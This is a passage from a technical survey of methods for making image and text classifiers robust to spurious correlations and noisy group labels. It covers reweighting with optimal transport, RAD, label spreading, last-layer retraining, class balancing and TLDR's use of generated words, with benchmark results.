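A labelled validation set can also determine the training weights directly, without a tag for each training example. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, build a reference set that gives most or all of its weight to minority groups. They compare each training example with the reference examples of its class, using features from a pretrained network. Optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, gives each training example a score $f_i$. The score is high if giving the example more weight would make the training set harder to turn into the reference set. The weights are

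$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-f_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-f_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how unequal they are. On Waterbirds, the average waterbird on land received 10.2 times the weight it would have had under uniform weighting, compared with 1.9 times for a waterbird on water. Weights also varied within groups. A waterbird in front of both land and water counted for more than one on open water, so this method, called POTER, treats mixed backgrounds gradually, as PG-DRO does.

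POTER reached 90.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, slightly above Group DRO with true labels in the same comparison (90.6% and 89.3%). POTER's scores come from reference sets with true labels, although Jo and colleagues also examined smaller and noisy sets. The method needs only clear examples of each minority group, so a language-based tagger could propose the reference images and a person could check them.

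### Ignoring the attribute labels

Stromberg and colleagues, whose theory predicts how noisy attribute labels reduce worst-group accuracy, propose doing without them in training. Their method, RAD (regularised annotation of domains), works as follows:

1. Train a network by standard training, and compute its features for half of the validation set.
2. Fit a linear classifier to these features with a very strong $\ell_1$ penalty, which leaves it only a few features to use. If the attribute predicts the class well, these are likely to be spurious ones.
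3. Flag the examples this classifier gets wrong as minority examples.
4. Refit the network's last layer on all the examples, multiplying the loss on flagged ones by a factor $c$.

Like JTT, RAD uses a biased model's mistakes, but it retrains only the last layer. When Stromberg and colleagues switched the penalty in step 2 to an $\ell_2$ penalty, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, worst-group accuracy fell from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments.

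The table compares RAD with the better of group upweighting and group downsampling at each level of random noise in the attribute labels.

| Dataset | RAD | Group balancing, 0% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 68.5 | 74.3 | 69.2 | 66.2 |
| CelebA | 83.5 | 86.1 | 84.1 | 83.0 |
| Coloured digits | 94.1 | 95.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| CivilComments | 81.6 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
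| Waterbirds | 92.5 | 92.1 | 91.7 | 92.1 |

According to the paper's abstract, RAD outperforms methods that rely on attribute labels on several datasets, even with only 5% noise in those labels. RAD was ahead at that level on CivilComments and Waterbirds, but it was also ahead there with no noise, because the data for refitting were already fairly balanced by attribute. On the three datasets where correct attribute labels clearly helped, group balancing still led at 5% noise. RAD overtook it at 10% on MultiNLI and CelebA, and at 15% on the digits dataset.

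RAD also needs true group labels for the other half of the validation set. Stromberg and colleagues use that half to choose both penalties and the factor $c$. They tried 20 values for each penalty and five for $c$, so a full search would compare 2,000 classifiers. On CelebA, the scores used to choose among them depend on only about 91 blond men. Stromberg and colleagues say that choosing settings without a clean held-out set remains an open problem.

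### When the class labels are wrong

RAD can also give extra weight to examples with wrong class labels. If a landbird on land is labeled "waterbird", the linear classifier will probably predict "landbird". RAD then counts this prediction as a mistake and gives the example more weight.

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, correct the class labels before running RAD. They replace each example's class label with the most common one among its $k$ nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. If 20% of labels are wrong at random and an example's 11 nearest neighbours all truly belong to its class, the chance that most of them have the wrong label is about 1%.

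| Wrong class labels | Waterbirds, RAD | With label spreading | CelebA, RAD | With label spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2 | 90.9 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| 10% | 79.3 | 90.7 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| 20% | 50.7 | 89.9 | 0.0 | 82.3 |
| 30% | 19.5 | 86.9 | 0.0 | 79.5 |

Label spreading assumes that the class labels are noisy, but the errors in language-inferred groups are in the attribute labels. The paper warns against using label spreading for attribute labels. A trained network places examples of the same class close together, but training doesn't require it to do the same for examples with the same background, so an image's neighbours indicate its attribute less reliably than its class.

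These results were also obtained with an original network trained on correct class labels and with errors spread evenly. When Jo and colleagues trained the whole network on noisy labels, RAD with label spreading reached only 68.9% on Waterbirds at 30% noise. When they restricted the errors to the minority groups, its accuracy fell from 88.1% with 10% of those labels wrong to 7.5% with 60% wrong. A majority vote among neighbours can't recover the right class if most of them are mislabelled. POTER still reached 78.3% at 60%, helped by a reference set with correct labels.

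### Choosing a strategy for inferred labels

Probabilities are the easiest option when the tagger already produces scores, as CLIP does. A language model that answers in one word needs an extra step, such as comparing its raw scores for "yes" and "no". Probabilities are most useful when many examples are ambiguous, but they can't correct for a description of the wrong attribute. Wang and colleagues' methods make sense if a guarantee matters more than average accuracy and someone has measured the tagger's errors in each group.

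True labels are most valuable when the tagger is unreliable in the field, as with chest drains, or when the minority group is so rare that even a small error rate would fill the inferred group with examples from other groups. If the tagger is already good, it takes less labeling to check only the examples it placed in minority groups.

RAD suits cases where the description is doubtful, or where about a tenth or more of the tags are wrong at random. It is a poor choice for chest X-rays whose disease labels come from reports, because it would upweight examples with wrong labels. It also ignores useful information when the tags are good. On MultiNLI, RAD scored 5.8 points below group balancing with correct labels, while PfR lost only 0.3 points by using Llama 2's tags instead of true ones.

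## Is retraining the last layer enough?

After standard training, LADDER, UNMASK and RAD refit only the network's final layer. This works only if the network has already learned the features that define the class but gives them too little weight. If those features are missing, even perfect group labels won't help, because a linear layer can only reweight what it receives.

### Has the network learned the right features?

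In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by removing the misleading cue. They trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background for 50% of birds | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Usual background for 95% of birds | 73.8 | 93.7 |
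| Usual background for every bird | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row was trained on no images of waterbirds on land. It did badly on ordinary images, but when the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds. Networks trained to predict the background showed the same pattern, with the bird as the misleading cue.

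Standard training does not always learn features this good. On coloured digits whose colour matched their class 99.5% of the time, it gave 0% accuracy on the worst group. Refitting the last layer raised this to 80.4%, still well below the 94.5% reached by a network trained without the correlation.

Pretraining also matters. Without pretraining on ImageNet, refitting gave only 53.9% on Waterbirds, which has fewer than 5,000 training images, but 85.0% on CelebA, which is much larger.

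Retraining only the last layer also reduced an ImageNet classifier's preference for texture much less than training the whole network did. On pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, the original classifier predicted the object that matched the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

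On the standard benchmarks, though, retraining the last layer is nearly enough. With true group labels, DFR's worst-group accuracy was within 1.5 points of Group DRO's on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and three points lower on MultiNLI.

### Why held-out data helps

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* reported gains from refitting the last layer on held-out data, even when that data was as skewed as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

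Their measurements did not support their first hypothesis, neural collapse, in which a network gives all training images of a class nearly the same features. The majority group would then dominate those features, while held-out images would stay spread out and allow a better boundary. But the features had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The refitted layer also moved very slowly towards the boundary with the widest margin, and a group's margin did not predict its accuracy well.

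Group balance was the better explanation. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the refit, keeping the amount of data constant. Refitting generally helped only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data. The refit's result was usually close to that of a whole network trained at the same ratio. The correlation between the two was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, about 0.8 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA.

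Last-layer retraining therefore has no special ability to remove a bias, but it benefits about as much from balanced data as full training does and takes much less compute. When groups are inferred, tagging errors matter largely because they leave the data partly imbalanced. Among waterbirds in the training set, the true ratio of land to water backgrounds is 0.05. Balancing with correct tags would raise it to 1. Balancing with tags that are wrong for a random 5% of images raises it to about 0.34, which is still a large improvement.

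The same reasoning explains why automatic feature reweighting (AFR), a 2023 method, works without group labels. It refits the last layer with a weight for each held-out example of

$$w_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the original network's probability for the correct class, $\beta_{y_i}$ balances the classes and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights differ. With $\gamma = 5$, an image that the network gives a 10% chance of being in its true class counts 55 times as much as one at 90%. Many of the badly predicted images belong to minority groups, so the weights improve the balance.

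But balance is only part of the explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared refits that all used balanced groups and true labels but differed in whether the network had already trained on the images. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Data for refitting the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, already seen | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
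| Training data, minority groups not yet seen | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |
| Validation data, not yet seen | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

On CelebA, keeping the minority group out of the original training raised the final result by more than eight points, probably because a network partly memorises the rare images it trains on, so their features no longer resemble those of new images. Inferring groups in the training set and refitting the last layer on the same images may therefore reduce accuracy. CLIP's tags don't depend on the classifier, so one could tag the images before training the classifier and hold back the inferred minority, although any minority images that CLIP missed would stay in training.

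### What can go wrong in full training

Training the whole network can create features that standard training did not, but it also makes memorising easier. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks until they fitted their training data almost perfectly, balancing the classes in different ways. On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling or upweighting the smaller class improved worst-group accuracy at first, but it then collapsed to about the level reached without balancing. The researchers believe the networks overfitted the minority group within the smaller class, whose examples were repeated most often or weighted most heavily. Stopping training early appeared to prevent the collapse.

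Hill and colleagues saw the same collapse on both datasets when they balanced by true groups. Giving every group the same total weight makes each blond man in CelebA count about 52 times as much as a woman without blond hair. When groups are inferred, images wrongly assigned to a small group get the same large weight, and a network that memorises them learns nothing about the class from the extra weight.

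Downsampling avoided the collapse, but balancing the classes in Waterbirds this way discards about 70% of the landbirds. This reduces the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, which lowered worst-group accuracy. CelebA's larger class has no small group, so downsampling it helped.

LaBonte and colleagues compromised by discarding examples from the larger class until it was two or three times the size of the smaller one, then upsampling the smaller class to balance them. This gave the best results on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), while plain downsampling remained best on CelebA (74.1%). Choosing the balancing method by worst-class accuracy led to the same choice on all three datasets as using worst-group accuracy. This is useful when group labels are unavailable, although the comparison covered only a few methods and was not a full search of training settings.

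Larger networks also did better, but only with suitable balancing. Even then, the minority group's features within a class almost always varied more along their main direction than the majority group's did. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that this difference contributes to the gap in accuracy, but they have not shown that it does.

### Why downsampling gives more variable results

*Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods* (2024) proves that upweighting and downsampling are equivalent for any data distribution when data is unlimited. Any difference in practice must therefore come from limited data or from the training procedure. In experiments, Stromberg and colleagues found that downsampling methods varied significantly more than upweighting methods.

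Downsampling chooses at random which examples to keep. A balanced subset of the Waterbirds training set contains 56 of the 3,498 landbirds on land, and two such subsets would share about one of those images. The average features of 56 random images vary about eight times as much from sample to sample as the average features of 3,498 would. Upweighting uses all the images every time, so it doesn't have this source of variation. But it still depends on the same 56 waterbirds on land, so its consistency between runs is weak evidence of how it would do with a different set of rare images.

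Averaging several draws, as DFR does, reduces the problem. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 85% with one draw and 88.6% with an average of three. Less variation doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, though. Hill and colleagues found that DFR did consistently better on CelebA with downsampling than with upweighting or upsampling.

*Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) proves that resampling produces no more variance in individual training steps than reweighting does, when each step draws new examples from the full dataset. This does not contradict the point above, because downsampling draws one subset and uses it throughout training.

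### Which layers do the language-based methods train?

The four main methods that infer groups from language differ in what they train and in how many labels they need.

| Method | What it trains | Where it needs inferred labels |
|---|---|---|
| B2T | The whole network | Full training set |
| PfR, on images | A linear layer on CLIP's frozen features | Full training set |
| LADDER | One last layer per hypothesis | Held-out images |
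| UNMASK | The last layer, or the network alongside a simple pattern-based model | Training texts, labelled by rules |

PfR takes its features from CLIP rather than from a network trained on the tagged images, so it should avoid the penalty for reusing training data. On the standard benchmarks, PfR and Kim and colleagues' B2T both came within three points of the results with true labels, so good results with inferred groups seem possible with either choice of layers.

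A smaller set of labels is easier to check. If gender tags for CelebA were wrong for a random 5% of images, the inferred group of blond men would contain about 2,460 training images but only about 320 validation images, which one person could look through in an afternoon.

The share of intruders is about the same in both sets, but chance affects a small set more. A held-out set a quarter of the size of the Waterbirds training set, with the same mix of groups, would have only 14 waterbirds on land. At a 5% error rate, that group would also contain about 13 intruders, and chance could easily make it 7 or 20. Without a check, a few wrong tags could noticeably change the refitted layer. Refitting can also overfit, because the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and DFR's balanced samples from Waterbirds have only 532 images. Without the $\ell_1$ penalty, DFR's worst-group accuracy fell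 from 92.9% to 87.7%.

An experiment can show which layers to train only if it keeps the labels fixed. Kirichenko and colleagues kept them fixed by using true labels on balanced validation images.

| Layers retrained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers, from scratch | 35.6% | 77.8% |

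The last row is an unfair test of full training, because a network can't learn to recognise birds from a few hundred images. Fine-tuning every layer from ImageNet weights on the same kind of data gave 89.3% and 84.4%. Training fewer layers therefore worked better with so few labelled images. The result may differ when the whole training set has labels.

UNMASK includes a rough comparison using inferred labels. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava found that refitting BERT's last layer worked better than a product of experts when they used the confirmed patterns, but worse when they used a list of insults. The two methods differ in both their training objective and the layers they train, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

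A cleaner experiment would tag a training set once with CLIP and start every run from the same standard-trained network. The runs would retrain the last layer, the last block or all layers, using the same images, group weights and rule for choosing settings. Repeating them with true group labels would show how much the tagging errors reduce accuracy at each depth. If retraining all layers memorises wrongly tagged images, it should lose the most accuracy. More runs on images set aside before the original training would separate this effect from the benefit of unseen data.

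### Retraining on words instead of images

In *TLDR*, Park, Jeong and Moon (2023) refit the last layer without any images from the minority groups. They use short texts such as "A photo of a duck" and "A photo of a forest", whose class and attribute they already know. This avoids errors from tagging images, but someone must still name the right attribute.

A classifier's last layer takes the classifier's own image features as input, so it can't directly use CLIP's text vectors, which lie in a different space. TLDR fits a linear map from CLIP's space to the classifier's by giving both models the same training images. If $z_I$ is CLIP's vector for an image, the map $W^\top z_I + b$ predicts the classifier's features for that image.

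Text needs one more correction. CLIP's vectors for an image and its matching caption differ by a nearly constant amount, $g = z_I - z_T$, which researchers call the modality gap. Putting a text vector $z_T$ through the map therefore gives

$$W^\top z_T + b = (W^\top z_I + b) - W^\top g$$

The last term is the error, which TLDR removes by fitting the map under the constraint $W^\top g = 0$, so that the map ignores the direction in which texts and images differ. Park and colleagues estimated $g$ from 1,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes, but ten gave similar results.

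The rest of the method has three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 writes up to 200 words for each class and each attribute value.
2. A filter drops any word that CLIP places closer to a different class or attribute value. It also drops class words that the original classifier, after the mapping, assigns to the wrong class.
3. TLDR combines every remaining class word with every attribute word by averaging their CLIP vectors, maps the averages and refits the last layer on equal numbers from each group.

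The table compares the results with other methods' results in the same tests. SpuCoAnimals has two classes of birds and two of dogs, each shown mostly on its usual background. SELF refits the last layer on images where an early version of the network and the final version disagree.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | SpuCoAnimals, worst group | SpuCoAnimals, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
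| Standard training | 72.2% | 47.6% | 6.3% | 81.3% |
| Group DRO, true labels | 88.2% | 90.3% | 39.5% | 47.1% |
| DFR, true labels | 92.5% | 86.6% | 22.4% | 68.4% |
| AFR | 87.4% | 79.4% | 16.2% | 59.9% |
| SELF | 91.4% | 79.4% | 7.3% | 86.7% |
| TLDR | 92.1% | 85.4% | 36.2% | 55.8% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, retraining on words with TLDR worked about as well as retraining on group-labelled images with DFR. On SpuCoAnimals, TLDR's worst-group accuracy was 14 points higher than DFR's, but its average accuracy was about 13 points lower. DFR also had very few minority images to learn from on that dataset. With a vision transformer in place of a ResNet, TLDR led DFR by more than nine points on CelebA but trailed it by almost 12 on SpuCoAnimals.

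TLDR also used true group labels on validation images to choose its settings and decide when to stop training. Without early stopping, it still reached 92.0% on Waterbirds and 84.1% on CelebA, but only 28.3% on SpuCoAnimals. Filtering the generated words mattered more without early stopping, since using all of them lowered the CelebA result to 76.0%.

The method can only use concepts that CLIP represents, so chest X-rays or satellite images would need a model trained for them. It also cannot add features that the classifier never learned.

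Generated images worked poorly in place of the words. When Park and colleagues refitted the last layer on 200 Stable Diffusion images per group, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was between 66% and 72%, no better than standard training. Many of the images meant to show a waterbird on land had water in the background.
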